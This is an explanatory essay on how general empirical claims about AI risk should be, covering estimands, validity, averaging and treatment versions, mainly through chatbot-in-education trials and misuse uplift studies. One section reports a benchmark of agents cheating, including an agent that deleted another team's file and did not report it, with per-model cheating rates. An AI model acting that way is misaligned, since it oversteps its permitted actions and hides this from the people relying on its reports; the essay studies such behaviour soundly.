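# Choosing the right level of abstraction for empirical claims about AI risk

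## What claims such as "chatbots harm learning" assert

"Chatbots harm learning" and "LLMs increase misuse" are common claims about the risks of artificial intelligence. A chatbot is a program that converses with its user, and most now run on a large language model (LLM), a neural network trained on a great deal of text. Misuse means using such a model to do harm, for example to break into computers or make a dangerous pathogen. Both claims are empirical because they concern what happens when people get access to AI, and researchers can test them. But they always test something narrower, such as one product in one group of schools over one term, and the results differ in size and sometimes in direction. Anyone who makes, combines or acts on such claims has to decide how general they should be.

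### The blanks in a claim

"Chatbots harm learning" doesn't specify which system the pupils had, how they used it, who they were, what they would have had instead, which outcome got worse, or when. "LLMs increase misuse" leaves out the same six details. The model's safeguards could be in place or removed. The user could be a curious teenager or a trained virologist, and the alternative could be a search engine or a helpful colleague. The outcome is also unclear, since "more misuse" could mean that more people try, that more of them succeed, or that the successful attempts do more damage.

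People do make these claims. MobileSyrup's *AI chatbots hurt Canadian teens' education, says McGill prof* (2026) makes the first one almost word for word in its title. In *Is AI making us dumber?*, published the same month, Rosen (2026) wrote that the effect depends on how people use AI: it can weaken learning when it replaces effort, while tools that offer guidance can help people hone their skills. The first claim doesn't specify the use, and specifying it can change the effect from harmful to helpful.

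Frequency of use matters too, at least in PISA, the international test of fifteen-year-olds run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). According to the OECD's *PISA findings on artificial intelligence use reading skills and learning* (2026), higher performers tend not to use AI. But *Students are using AI in school and test scores are down* (Hong, 2026) reports from the same results that students who use it once or twice a week score about as well as those who never do. Neither finding establishes harm, because struggling students may turn to AI more often. The OECD also warned that the results do not prove causation, according to El Mostrador's *Conclusiones PISA 2025* (2026).

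Experimenters have to specify details that the title of their paper may leave out. Knowledge at Wharton's *Without guardrails generative AI can harm education* describes an experiment in Turkey in which researchers gave some high-school students a plain chat interface called GPT Base for maths practice, and gave others GPT Tutor, which offers hints instead of answers. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave people about ten minutes of AI help and then took it away. In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues tested a study assistant at the University of Maryland over a semester. The Maryland result is in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely scores spread around their average.

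| | Turkish maths trial | Ten-minute trials | Maryland course trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | GPT Base or GPT Tutor, both on GPT-4 | An AI assistant | A study assistant on GPT-4o, linked to course materials |
| Use | Help during practice sessions | Help with arithmetic and reading tasks | Optional, through the course website |
| Users | Nearly 1,000 high-school students | 1,222 participants | 2,379 undergraduates |
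| Compared with | Textbooks and similar resources | No AI at any point | The same or similar courses without the assistant |
| Outcome | Grades without AI | Performance without AI, and giving up | Final course grade |
| When | After access ended | Right after the AI help | End of the fall 2025 semester |
| Result | 17% lower with GPT Base; safeguards in GPT Tutor removed most of the loss | Worse performance, more giving up | 0.29 to 0.37 SD lower |

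A hurried reader could file all three under "chatbots harm learning", but the first six rows have little in common. Measuring a different outcome would even reverse the Turkish result. *Generative AI can harm learning* reports that while students had the AI, those with GPT Base did 48% better on their practice problems and those with GPT Tutor did 127% better. The same issue arises in programming courses. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) pooled eleven estimates from ten studies and found an average gain of 0.14 SD (95% confidence interval −0.18 to 0.47), so the average could plausibly be a small loss or a decent gain. The studies' results varied far more than chance would explain, and they depended partly on whether students kept the AI during the test.

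A claim's level of abstraction is how much of the variation in these blanks it ignores. "GPT Base, used for maths practice, lowered Turkish students' later unassisted grades by 17% compared with textbooks" is at a low level. "Chatbots that hand over answers reduce what students can do alone" is higher, because it drops the country, the subject, the product and the size of the effect. "Chatbots harm learning" is higher still, and it covers GPT Tutor, for which the trial found little of the harm. Each step up extends the claim to cases that nobody has tested, which can be reasonable if there is evidence that the dropped detail makes little difference.

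### Model, system and deployment

Even "which system" is harder to answer than it looks, because people use "the AI" to mean the model, the system or the deployment. For the Maryland study assistant, the model is GPT-4o, a trained network that many different products can use. The system is the assistant that the university built on it, which looks up passages in materials the instructor has chosen and then either answers directly or guides the student towards an answer. The deployment is that assistant in use by particular students for particular purposes, such as a chemistry class revising for an exam.

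Each of these can change without the others. The university could put a newer model behind the assistant, an instructor could switch it from giving answers to tutoring, or a student could use it to check finished work instead of asking for solutions. A result about the deployment therefore may not hold for GPT-4o in general, and is even less likely to hold for LLMs as a whole.

The Maryland deployment was also quite different from what the word "tutor" suggests. In *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, Bartanen (2026), an education professor, points out that only about 15% of the students with access ever opened the assistant, and that only two instructors had it in tutoring mode at the end of term. Bartanen therefore doubts that the assistant could have caused so large a drop in grades. Whatever caused the drop, the trial is weak evidence about sustained AI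 tutoring because hardly any of the students received it.

*AI Snake Oil* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) compares the word "AI", which covers both ChatGPT and the software that banks use to assess loan applicants, to "vehicle" in an imagined world that has no other word for any means of transport. People there argue furiously about whether vehicles are good for the environment, and nobody notices that one side means bikes and the other means trucks. When rocketry advances, the press reports that vehicles have become faster, and customers call their dealers to ask for the new models.

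"Chatbot" is a narrower word, but it still covers uses with very different effects. The World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital* presents a study of broad AI use in China, where monthly exam scores fell by 1.4 SD after five months, alongside a study of AI tutoring in Nigeria, where learning rose by 0.31 SD. The Chinese study followed about 27,000 secondary-school students who used AI however they liked. *The Penalty Students Pay for Using AI* (Riley, 2026) reports that about half of those who took it up were handing over all their homework within five months. Two people can argue about "AI in education" without disagreeing about any fact if one is thinking of that homework and the other of the Nigerian tutoring.

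### What a trial estimates

"Harm" and "increase" are causal verbs, and researchers usually support causal claims with a randomized trial. Chance decides which participants get the intervention, so the groups do not differ systematically at the start, and a later difference larger than chance would produce is an effect of the intervention. Such evidence is scarce in education. Riley cites a Stanford review that found credible causal evidence in only 20 of more than 800 studies of AI.

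The **control condition** is what the comparison group has instead of the chatbot, and it always includes some help. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 16 researchers who run such trials. They described control groups with access to basic internet search, other software or human experts. The same chatbot could look very useful in a trial that compares it with internet search and useless in one that compares it with an expert.

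The reasoning behind these trials uses **potential outcomes**. Each participant *i* has two: Yᵢ(1), the score with access to the AI, and Yᵢ(0), the score without it. The effect on that person is the difference, Yᵢ(1) − Yᵢ(0), which nobody can observe because a student who has practised with the chatbot cannot also have practised without it.

Researchers can still estimate the **average treatment effect**, the mean of these differences across a stated population, or E[Y(1) − Y(0)]. In a randomized experiment, they can do this by subtracting the control group's mean score from the treatment group's. If students with the chatbot average 61 points and students without it average 65, the estimate is −4 points, though some students may have gained while others lost more.

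An **estimand** is the exact quantity that a study sets out to estimate: which intervention, against what, for whom, on which outcome, and when. Specifying it means filling in the six blanks before anyone collects data. In Maryland the main estimand was the effect of offering students the assistant, which differs from the effect of using it because so few students did. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends choosing the estimand in advance, because researchers who have seen the results can drift towards whichever version looks best.

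**Uplift** is the change in what people can do with AI compared with a stated control condition. Under this definition, uplift can be zero or negative, but the word, which comes up mostly in work on misuse, suggests an improvement. Paskov and colleagues call "human uplift study" a misnomer because some of these studies find no improvement. Organisations also use the word differently. The UK's AI safety institute has tied uplift studies to bad actors and real-world harm, while OpenAI has used the word for differences between versions of a model.

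### Whether the trial supports the claim

A trial can provide good evidence on the question it tested but poor evidence for the claim in a headline about it. Methodologists classify the ways this can happen by the kind of validity that is lacking.

- **Construct validity** is the degree to which the things a study used and measured match the ideas in its conclusion.
- **Internal validity** is the degree to which the intervention, and not something else, produced the difference within the study.
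- **External validity** is the degree to which the effect holds for other people, settings, systems and outcomes.

The Chinese study has an internal validity problem because its students chose whether to use AI. The World Bank raises the case of children whose parents have moved away for work. Losing a parent's supervision could both push a child towards AI and lower the child's marks, which would make AI look responsible for the lower marks. Random assignment addresses this kind of problem, but it doesn't justify testing one model and drawing a conclusion about "AI assistance", which *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* lists as a failure of construct validity. Nor does it justify extrapolating from a ten-minute effect to a school year. Liu, Christian and colleagues are careful to describe long-term erosion of skills as a risk if the effects accumulate,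 though their title omits that condition.

The construct is probably the hardest part of the claim "LLMs increase misuse". Researchers cannot recruit real attackers, so they work with students or professionals whose motives are quite different. They also have to pick one or a few of the many routes to harm so that they have something they can measure. One expert whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed warned that finding no uplift on one route does not rule out uplift on the routes nobody studied. The trial also measures ability, whereas the claim, read literally, is about how often people do harm. Inferring how often people do harm from their ability requires further assumptions about who wants to cause harm and what stops them now.

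### Why the level matters in practice

The wording of "chatbots harm learning" matters because the label covers products that have different effects and that people can choose between. A school that hears only this claim can ban chatbots or ignore the warning, but if it knows about the gap between GPT Base and GPT Tutor, it can also buy the one with the safeguards. Developers make such choices too, often on behalf of everyone else. The Maryland assistant gave direct answers by default and few instructors changed the setting, so whoever picked the default largely decided what kind of help students got.

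Regulators face the same problem with higher stakes. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Claims About AI*, suggest that policymakers ask what someone is claiming, what they tested, and whether the two match. Their example is GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. A high score supports the claim that a model can answer questions of that type, but falls well short of showing general scientific reasoning. They argue that because the EU's AI Act already uses benchmark results to classify models by risk, a mismatch could make unsafe systems look safe or put needless restrictions on safe ones. The same questions apply to misuse. A trial that finds no uplift from a well-guarded commercial chatbot provides little evidence about a model that anyone can download and strip of its safeguards, yet a rule written for "LLMs" would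 treat the two alike.

A claim can also be too narrow. The Maryland trial tested GPT-4o in the autumn of 2025, but a university choosing a study assistant at the end of 2026 will be comparing newer models. A claim about GPT-4o alone would be accurate but almost useless to that university.

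## How one average can hide opposite effects

A university that wants to make a claim about more than one model needs evidence from several, and it usually averages the results to get a single claim. Claims that cover many kinds of use also depend on averages. But an average of +0.05 could come from a small benefit in every case, or from a large benefit in some cases and a large harm in others, and a reader can't tell which from the average alone.

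### Shares and effects

One way to calculate an average treatment effect is to sort the population into contexts, such as classes that set different kinds of homework, find the mean effect in each context, and then average those means in proportion to the size of each context. The answer is the same as the mean of everyone's individual effects, because sorting people only changes the order of the addition. If *s* is a context's share of the population and *e* is the mean effect there, then

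average effect = s₁e₁ + s₂e₂ + … + sₖeₖ

Each person belongs to exactly one context, so the shares add up to 1. The contexts must also be things the intervention doesn't change, such as the homework a teacher had already planned.

The average therefore depends on each group's share of the sample as well as the effect within that group. Suppose a chatbot raises students' later unassisted test scores by 0.25 SD in classes whose assignments prompt them to explain their reasoning, and lowers them by 0.15 SD in classes whose assignments invite copying. Two teams run large randomized trials of this chatbot in different school districts.

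| Invented example | District 1 | District 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Students with assignments that prompt explanation (+0.25) | 70% | 30% |
| Students with assignments that invite copying (−0.15) | 30% | 70% |
| Calculation | 0.70 × 0.25 − 0.30 × 0.15 | 0.30 × 0.25 − 0.70 × 0.15 |
| Average effect | +0.13 SD | −0.03 SD |

One team reports that chatbots help learning, and the other reports that they harm it. Both trials are sound. For each kind of class, the chatbot has the same effect in both districts, and only the mix of assignments differs between them. Someone who reads both papers will probably look instead for a mistake in one of them or for some difference between the students.

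Bigger samples wouldn't settle the disagreement. With 10,000 students in each arm of each trial, the 95% confidence intervals would run from about 0.10 to 0.16 in the first district and from about −0.06 to just under zero in the second. More data would make each team more certain of the average for its own mix, so the two results would look even harder to reconcile.

Each ten-point change in the percentage of students whose assignments prompt explanation moves the average effect by 0.04 SD, and the average is zero when that percentage is 37.5%. A trial in a district with that mix would find no average effect, and the researchers might well report that the chatbot makes no difference, even though it helped in one kind of class and did harm in the other.

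In a review that pools many studies, the shares can be even more arbitrary. In the review of programming courses described earlier, some studies let students keep the AI during the test and others didn't. The number of each kind depended on which studies researchers chose to run, and that mix may not match what happens in programming courses. A different set of equally good studies could have produced a different average. The effect in any one new course could differ from the average even more, which is why some reviews also report a prediction interval.

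### Simpson's paradox is a different problem

In **Simpson's paradox**, a pattern that holds within every group disappears or reverses when the groups are combined. *Simpson's Paradox in Clinical Research* (Bonovas and Piovani, 2023) credits Karl Pearson and Udny Yule with noticing it around 1900 and Edward Simpson with showing in 1951 how combined tables can produce it. The standard example compares success rates for two surgical treatments of kidney stones.

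| | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Small stones | 93% (81 of 87) | 87% (234 of 270) |
| Large stones | 73% (192 of 263) | 69% (55 of 80) |
| All stones | 78% (273 of 350) | 83% (289 of 350) |

Treatment A did better than B on both small and large stones, but B did better overall because A's patients were harder to treat. Three quarters of them had large stones, compared with less than a quarter of B's. Stone size is a confounder, meaning it influences both which treatment patients get and how well they do.

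Stone size could reverse the ranking of the treatments only because it matters more to success than the choice of treatment does. In *Simpson’s Paradox is suppression, but Lord’s Paradox is neither*, success rates differ by 16 percentage points between small and large stones but by only 5 between the treatments.

The remedy is to weight both treatments' success rates by the same shares of small and large stones. *Causal Confirmation Measures* uses the shares among all 700 patients and finds that A is better. About 51% had small stones, so A's success rate becomes 0.51 × 93% + 0.49 × 73%, or about 83%, and B's becomes about 78%. The original rates were about 78% for A and 83% for B.

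The homework trials don't need this correction. Each team assigned the chatbot at random, so its treatment and control groups had the same mix of assignments, apart from chance, even though the mix differed between trials. In the kidney-stone data, the mix of cases differed between the groups being compared, so the overall figures are misleading about the treatments even for those 700 patients.

Comparing the overall result with the effects in each context helps tell the two problems apart. If both groups have the same mix of contexts, the average effect must lie between the smallest and largest effects in any context. Both homework results do, since +0.13 and −0.03 fall between −0.15 and +0.25. In the kidney-stone data, A's advantage is about 6 points for small stones and 4 for large ones, so A could not come out 5 points worse overall if both treatments had the same mix of stone sizes.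 An overall result outside the range is a sign that the groups had different mixes. A result inside the range doesn't rule this out, because confounding can be too weak to cause a reversal.

The danger is greatest in studies without random assignment. Rojanaworarit (2020), in *Misleading Epidemiological and Statistical Evidence in the Presence of Simpson's Paradox*, simulated three common observational study designs and produced Simpson's paradox in all three. Surveys of AI use in schools are observational too. If struggling students turn to AI more often, as they may have done in the PISA results, AI users could score lower overall even if AI helped both weak and strong students.

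Splitting the data can also mislead. Suppose a chatbot gets more students to finish their homework, and a researcher compares only those who finished. The finishers with the chatbot include weaker students who would otherwise have given up, so the chatbot looks worse than it is. The overall comparison is right here because finishing is a result of the intervention, not a cause of who received it. Researchers can't tell from the numbers alone whether to split the data. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* covers an approach in which researchers state what they think influences what by drawing causal graphs, diagrams with arrows from causes to effects.

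Philosophers disagree about whether Simpson's paradox is inherently causal. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed much of the theory of causal graphs, thinks it is, and calls a case without a causal question a mere "Simpson's reversal". Dong, Cai and Zhao agree that cases with and without a causal question differ, but think it is ad hoc to settle the matter by definition. This disagreement matters little for claims about AI risk, because "harm" and "increase" are causal words.

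### Averaging over systems

A claim such as "AI agents cheat on their tasks" averages over systems as well as uses. An agent is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out a task largely on its own. In December 2026, the AI safety company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one example, in which an agent had to free up space in file storage shared by several teams. The agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and didn't report it.

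Gray Swan tested 20 models, and the table lists nine of them. The figures for the GPT-6.2 and Gemini 4 models are on Gray Swan's site, and Faisal reports the rest.

| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
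| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The unweighted mean of these nine rates is 18.3%. Gemini 4 Hydrogen comes close to that, but seven of the other eight models are more than ten points away. Saying that "AI agents cheat about 18% of the time" would greatly overstate the rate for the models at the top of the table and greatly understate it for the two at the bottom.

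The 18.3% average gives each of the nine models equal weight, however many people use it, so it isn't the rate at which agents cheat in practice, even if they behaved at work exactly as they do in the test. Suppose the four models with the lowest rates did 80% of the work, in equal parts, and the other five split the rest equally. The average would be 8.2%. If Gemini 3.8 Flash did half of the work and the other eight shared the rest, it would be 37.8%. These shares are invented, but real ones would also affect the average, and they can change within weeks when a popular product switches models.

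Naming the developer doesn't help much. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and its Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The average for this pair could be 13.5% or 57.3%, depending on which of them did nine tenths of the work. "Gemini 4" is a better label. According to Faisal, the models in that family had rates between 8.0% and 19.5%, so every one of them cheated in less than a fifth of runs. A range or an upper limit can hold for each system that a claim covers, which a mean seldom does.

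Each rate in the table is an average over 25 equally weighted scenarios. A rate of 62.8% could mean that the agent cheated in roughly that share of runs in every scenario, or that it nearly always cheated in sixteen scenarios and hardly ever in the other nine. The difference matters to a company that wants an agent for only one kind of work. Faisal gives an interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, so small differences between neighbours in the table may be due to chance, but chance does not explain the gap between Google's two models.

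An intervention that reduces cheating on average can still increase it in some models. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, found that instructions against cheating cut the average rate across 22 models from 33.0% to 8.5% but raised the rate in four of them. Each model had only 23 tasks, so some of those increases may be due to chance.

### When an average is the right quantity

An average effect is still what a decision-maker needs if the subgroups it averages over appear in the same proportions as in the target population and the decision has to apply to everyone alike.

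Suppose a ministry must allow or ban the invented chatbot in every school, and 70% of the country's students have assignments that prompt explanation. Allowing it would raise the mean score by 0.13 SD, and the ministry can choose on that basis without knowing which classes gain. The second district's result is correct for that district, but it would lead the ministry to the wrong choice because the share of students with such assignments is different there than in the country as a whole.

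If the ministry can set different rules for different assignments, it most needs to know how each rule affects scores on each assignment, which the average doesn't show. The table gives the change in the mean score under each rule, compared with a ban.

| Invented example | 70% of students have assignments that prompt explanation | 30% do |
|---|---|---|
| Ban the chatbot | 0 | 0 |
| Allow it everywhere | +0.13 SD | −0.03 SD |
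| Allow it only with assignments that prompt explanation | +0.175 SD | +0.075 SD |

Allowing the chatbot only where it helps is the best rule in both columns. In the second column, a ministry that knew only the average would ban the chatbot and miss a gain of 0.075 SD. The average also hides who loses, because one student's gain cancels another's loss. A ministry could reasonably reject a policy with a positive average effect if the students it harms were already behind.

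Weighting groups by their shares of the target population is especially important for claims about misuse. Most chatbot users don't want to make a weapon, so the average uplift across all users mainly reflects people who will never try. The claim that LLMs increase misuse is about the people who might try, and their skills and resources may be very different from the typical user's.

Researchers often can't know what mix of contexts their readers will face, but they can publish the effect in each context along with the average. A third district, with half its students in each kind of class, could then work out its own figure: 0.50 × 0.25 − 0.50 × 0.15 = +0.05 SD. It would have to assume that the chatbot has the same effect in each kind of class as it did in the trials, and it would need to survey what its teachers set to learn its own shares. With only the two published averages, +0.13 and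 −0.03, it couldn't tell whether to expect a gain or a loss.

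## Specifying the intervention

Both of the invented school districts used the same chatbot, so only the mix of assignments could make their results differ. Two real trials of "ChatGPT access" could also differ in the model, the instructions given to it and the rules about what students may ask for. Each combination of these is a **treatment version**, one of the interventions that a single label can cover. If versions have different effects, a result for "ChatGPT access" depends on which versions the students got.

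### The assumption of no hidden versions

The effect of ChatGPT access on a particular student's test score is a single number only if every version of access would lead to the same score for that student. Researchers who work with potential outcomes usually assume this. Lundberg (2019), in *Versions of Treatment*, quotes the standard wording of Guido Imbens and Donald Rubin, which rules out versions of a treatment that lead to different potential outcomes for the same person. Versions can still differ in ways that don't affect the outcome. For example, the chatbot's background could be blue or grey, since the colour presumably doesn't affect test scores. *Toward New Directions in Human Biology* likewise allows versions of an exposure to differ between people, as long as the differences don't meaningfully change its effect.

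When the assumption fails, a randomized trial still estimates an average effect over whatever versions occurred. This average is calculated like the earlier one over contexts, except that it weights each version by the share of students who got it. Those shares depend on what the researchers bought, what the supplier changed and what the users clicked on, whereas the share of classes with a certain kind of homework is a fact about a district that a ministry can survey. A school that buys one product needs the effect of that product, and an average over several may be a poor guide to it.

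Hidden versions can also be mistaken for differences between people. Suppose students from richer families pay for a stronger model while everyone else uses the free one, and a study finds that "AI use" helps richer students more. Both groups may respond to AI in the same way but be using different models. Surveys are especially prone to this problem because respondents group different versions under one answer. In Lundberg's example, a "yes" to whether someone completed college covers every institution and every subject. A "yes" to whether a student uses AI for schoolwork covers at least as wide a range.

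*Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations* (Spirtes and Scheines, 2004) shows how badly a trial can mislead when nobody knows that the intervention has more than one version. In its invented example, total cholesterol has two components, HDL, which prevents heart disease, and LDL, which causes it, but researchers believe that total cholesterol itself causes heart disease.

| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Chance of heart disease |
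|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 40% |
| High | Low | Medium | 10% |
| Low | High | Medium | 80% |
| High | High | High | 30% |

Across the invented population, the rate is about 48%. Bringing a patient's total cholesterol to "medium" could cut the risk to 10% or raise it to 80%, depending on which drug the doctor uses.

Random assignment wouldn't reveal the problem. If every patient in the treatment group took a drug that leaves HDL high and LDL low, the researchers would find a rate of 10% and might recommend medium cholesterol to everyone. If half took that drug and half took one that does the opposite, the rate would be 45%, and medium cholesterol would seem to make hardly any difference. Spirtes and Scheines think researchers in this position could report the whole range of possible effects, state how likely each version is and average accordingly, or admit that they can't tell.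 Reporting one trial's result as "the effect" of medium cholesterol is misleading.

The paper also describes a case in which both ways of reaching medium cholesterol lead to a 30% chance of heart disease, so a doctor can ignore the difference between them. But HDL also causes another disease in this example, and the chance of that disease is 90% when HDL is high and 20% when it is low. "Medium cholesterol" is therefore precise enough for a claim about heart disease but too vague for a claim about the other disease. Similarly, "GPT-4 access" could easily be precise enough for a claim about one test score and too vague for a claim about another.

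### How much precision a causal claim needs

In 1854 the physician John Snow traced a cholera outbreak in London to water from a pump in Broad Street. The epidemiologist Miguel Hernán used the case in *Does Water Kill?* (2016) to show how much a simple causal question can leave out. As Lundberg sets out the steps, Hernán narrows "Does drinking water kill?" to fresh water, then to a single swig, then to a swig from the Broad Street pump, and then to one between 31 August and 10 September. He then adds a comparison, drinking only from other pumps, and finally specifies that people who develop diarrhoea don't start rehydration treatment. He advises adding detail until "no meaningful vagueness remains".

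*Causal Inference* (2024), Hernán's textbook with James Robins, applies this to body weight. A man called Zeus gains 20 kg by the age of 40. He has a fatal heart attack at 49 if he gains the weight by exercising less, but not if he gains it by eating more, so the effect of gaining 20 kg has no single value for him. Hernán concludes that the effect of obesity on mortality isn't a good scientific question. A trial of heart transplants avoids the problem with a protocol that specifies the surgical technique, anaesthesia, aftercare and immunosuppressive drugs. Without the protocol, each surgeon might perform a different version of the operation.

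Pearl (2018), in *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*, defends the view that obesity has a well-defined effect. In Pearl's theory, that effect is what would happen if nature changed a person's body fat and left everything else alone, whether or not any doctor could do it. The side effects of diet and exercise are not effects of obesity. People talk sensibly about how tyre pressure affects a bumpy ride, even though they can only change the pressure by changing the amount of air, its temperature or its volume. Pearl adds that if a cause had to have the same effect however people changed it, blood pressure would have no well-defined effect on any organ.

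Pearl also thinks such effects are useful because they are stable. Governments can't simply stop people smoking, but they can restrict cigarette advertising. Researchers still want to know what smoking does to the lungs, because that effect is much the same in every country, while the response to advertising depends on the culture. Someone who knows the effect of smoking can use it to assess taxes, school programmes and advertising bans.

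Vandenbroucke, Broadbent and Pearce (2016), in *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology*, argue against the demand for precision itself. Hernán and a co-author had treated an hour of strenuous exercise a day as a well-defined intervention, unlike obesity. But that hour could be spent running, cycling, or playing rugby or boxing, which may have very different effects on mortality. Specifying "running" leaves open whether that means sprinting or middle distance, and each further detail leaves others open. Researchers also can't know in advance which details matter, because finding out takes the same studies they are supposed to postpone. Sometimes the details hardly matter. For example, blood pressure drugs work through several different mechanisms, and patients generally benefit whichever one they take.

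Defenders of the stricter approach have conceded part of this. *The formal approach to quantitative causal inference in epidemiology* says that an intervention doesn't have to be something people can currently do, as long as it is specific enough. Broadbent, Vandenbroucke and Pearce's *Authors’ Reply* (2016) welcomes a similar clarification from other defenders, but objects that nobody has yet defined "well-defined intervention".

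The critics are right that a causal claim can be meaningful and well supported without a full specification of the intervention, and that no specification is ever complete. Epidemiologists established that smoking causes lung cancer without settling how people would start or stop. Hernán and Robins accept the second point. They write in their textbook that absolute precision is neither necessary nor possible, and they are content to ignore details such as whether a runner goes round the park clockwise. The remaining dispute is mostly about who has to show that a missing detail is harmless.

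Hernán's warning still applies when someone has to choose an intervention, and Pearl's own theory supports it. Pearl treats instructions such as "paint the wall red or blue" as a special case, because they produce a range of values instead of one unless the researcher adds assumptions. "Give the students a chatbot" is also such an instruction, so the result for one chatbot is one value from the range.

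Claims about chatbots can resemble either of Pearl's examples. "Students learn less when they copy answers than when they work them out" is like the claim about smoking. It concerns what students do, so it could hold for any chatbot, or for a person who gives students answers. "Giving students a chatbot lowers their exam scores by 17%" is more like the claim about one advertising campaign. A school choosing a product needs to know what that product does, but the claim about copying can help it guess which features to look at. The claim about copying needs separate evidence, though, because researchers usually assign students to chatbots and let them decide whether to copy.

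### The Turkish maths trial in detail

In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave some students one version of a model and other students another, so the trial shows directly that a label such as "GPT-4 access" can cover different interventions. According to their working paper, *Generative AI can harm learning*, the trial took place at one large high school in the autumn of 2023, with nearly 1,000 students from about fifty classes in the 9th to the 11th grade. Each class had four 90-minute sessions, which together covered about 15% of the term's mathematics.

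Each session began with the teacher reviewing a topic and solving examples on the board. Students then worked through practice problems, the only part of the session that differed between groups. The control classes had their course books and notes, and the other classes also had laptops with either GPT Base or GPT Tutor. Everyone then put the books and laptops away and took an exam in which each problem closely resembled one from the practice. Both the practice and the exam counted towards students' grades, and independent graders marked them.

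The school had already assigned students to ordinary classes at random, and the researchers assigned whole classes to the three groups. They left the honours classes out of the main analysis because the school doesn't fill those at random. Five class sessions had problems, such as laptops arriving late, but the researchers still counted those students in their assigned group. The estimates therefore measure the effect of offering a chatbot, as in Maryland.

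The table shows the scores converted to a scale of 0 to 100. The approximate 95% confidence intervals are calculated from the standard errors in the working paper.

| | Control | GPT Base, compared with control | GPT Tutor, compared with control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice, with AI for the two chatbot groups | 28.4 | +13.7 points (48% higher) | +36.1 points (127% higher) |
| Exam, without AI | 32.1 | −5.4 points (17% lower) | −0.4 points (about 1% lower) |
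| 95% interval for the exam difference | | −9.7 to −1.1 | −2.9 to +2.1 |

The 17% is relative to a low average score, so the loss was about five points out of a hundred. The interval for GPT Tutor runs from a small loss to a small gain, and even that loss is much smaller than the one estimated for GPT Base. Students with GPT Base didn't think they had learned less, and those with GPT Tutor overestimated how well they had done on the exam.

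The two chatbots looked identical and differed only in their system instructions, the text a model receives before the user's first message. GPT Base's instructions included the problem and told the model to tutor the student but also to follow the student's instructions carefully. A student who asked for the answer usually got one. GPT Tutor's instructions told the model to ask for the student's own work first, give hints gradually, and never provide the full solution. They also contained the correct solution, along with common mistakes and teachers' advice on responding to them.

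If the researchers had given each version to half of the chatbot classes and reported a single result for "GPT-4 access", they would have found an average loss of about 2.9 points, or 9%, which would not have been accurate for either chatbot.

The working paper's title claims that generative AI *can* harm learning, and one harmful version is enough to support that. "GPT-4 harms learning" would require the harm to occur with GPT-4 in general, but it mostly disappeared when the instructions changed. The published title narrows the claim by adding "without guardrails". This still goes slightly beyond the evidence if readers take "guardrails" to mean any safeguard a developer might add, because the trial tested only one set.

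The trial also tested GPT Tutor's features as a package. The tutor gave hints instead of answers, and it had the correct solutions. Either feature could have prevented the loss, or the two might only work together. To separate them, researchers would need two more groups, one using a tutor that gives hints without having the solutions, and another using a tutor that has the solutions and is free to share them. A school that tells an ordinary chatbot to "only give hints" is using a version the trial didn't test.

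Bastani and colleagues have some evidence about which change mattered. They asked GPT Base for the answer to each of the 57 practice problems ten times, and it was right only 51% of the time. If wrong answers had taught students bad mathematics, those students should have done especially badly on exam problems that matched the ones GPT Base got wrong through faulty reasoning. They found no clear sign of this, although the same errors did lower practice scores. Arithmetic errors should be easier for students to spot than reasoning errors, but they lowered practice scores about as much, which suggests that many students were copying without checking. The students' messages also suggest copying. Students with GPT Base mostly asked for the answer, while those with GPT Tutor wrote more messages per problem and more often asked for help or offered their own attempt.

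This makes copying the most likely explanation and the hints the most likely remedy. But the researchers didn't assign students to copy, so the evidence for that explanation is weaker than the evidence that GPT Base lowered scores.

The trial doesn't support some other popular readings. GPT Tutor students did no better than the control group once they lost access to the AI, so the trial doesn't show that guarded chatbots improve learning. Each exam came at the end of the same 90-minute session as the practice, so the trial doesn't show lasting damage either. It also provides little evidence about a student alone at home with ChatGPT, since these students had one chat window, a set list of problems, and a teacher and a member of the research staff in the room.

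### What to specify

In an AI trial, the equivalent of the transplant protocol has at least eight parts. The last column gives invented examples of changes that could plausibly alter the result.

| Part | What to write down | A change that could matter |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The supplier's exact identifier, the settings and the dates of use | The supplier puts a new model behind the same product name |
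| System instructions | The full text, including anything the supplier adds, if known | The model gives hints instead of answers |
| Tools | Web search, running code, access to documents, memory of earlier chats | The model can read the course textbook |
| Safeguards | Filters and refusals, and who can switch them off | The model starts refusing questions about one topic |
| Interface | Where users find the system and what they see | The chat opens next to each problem instead of on a separate site |
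| User training | What users learn about the system before they start | An hour of practice with feedback |
| Permitted uses | Which tasks users may bring to it, and how anyone enforces the limits | Students may use it for homework as well as revision |
| Duration | The length and number of sessions, and how long access lasts | One afternoon becomes a school year |

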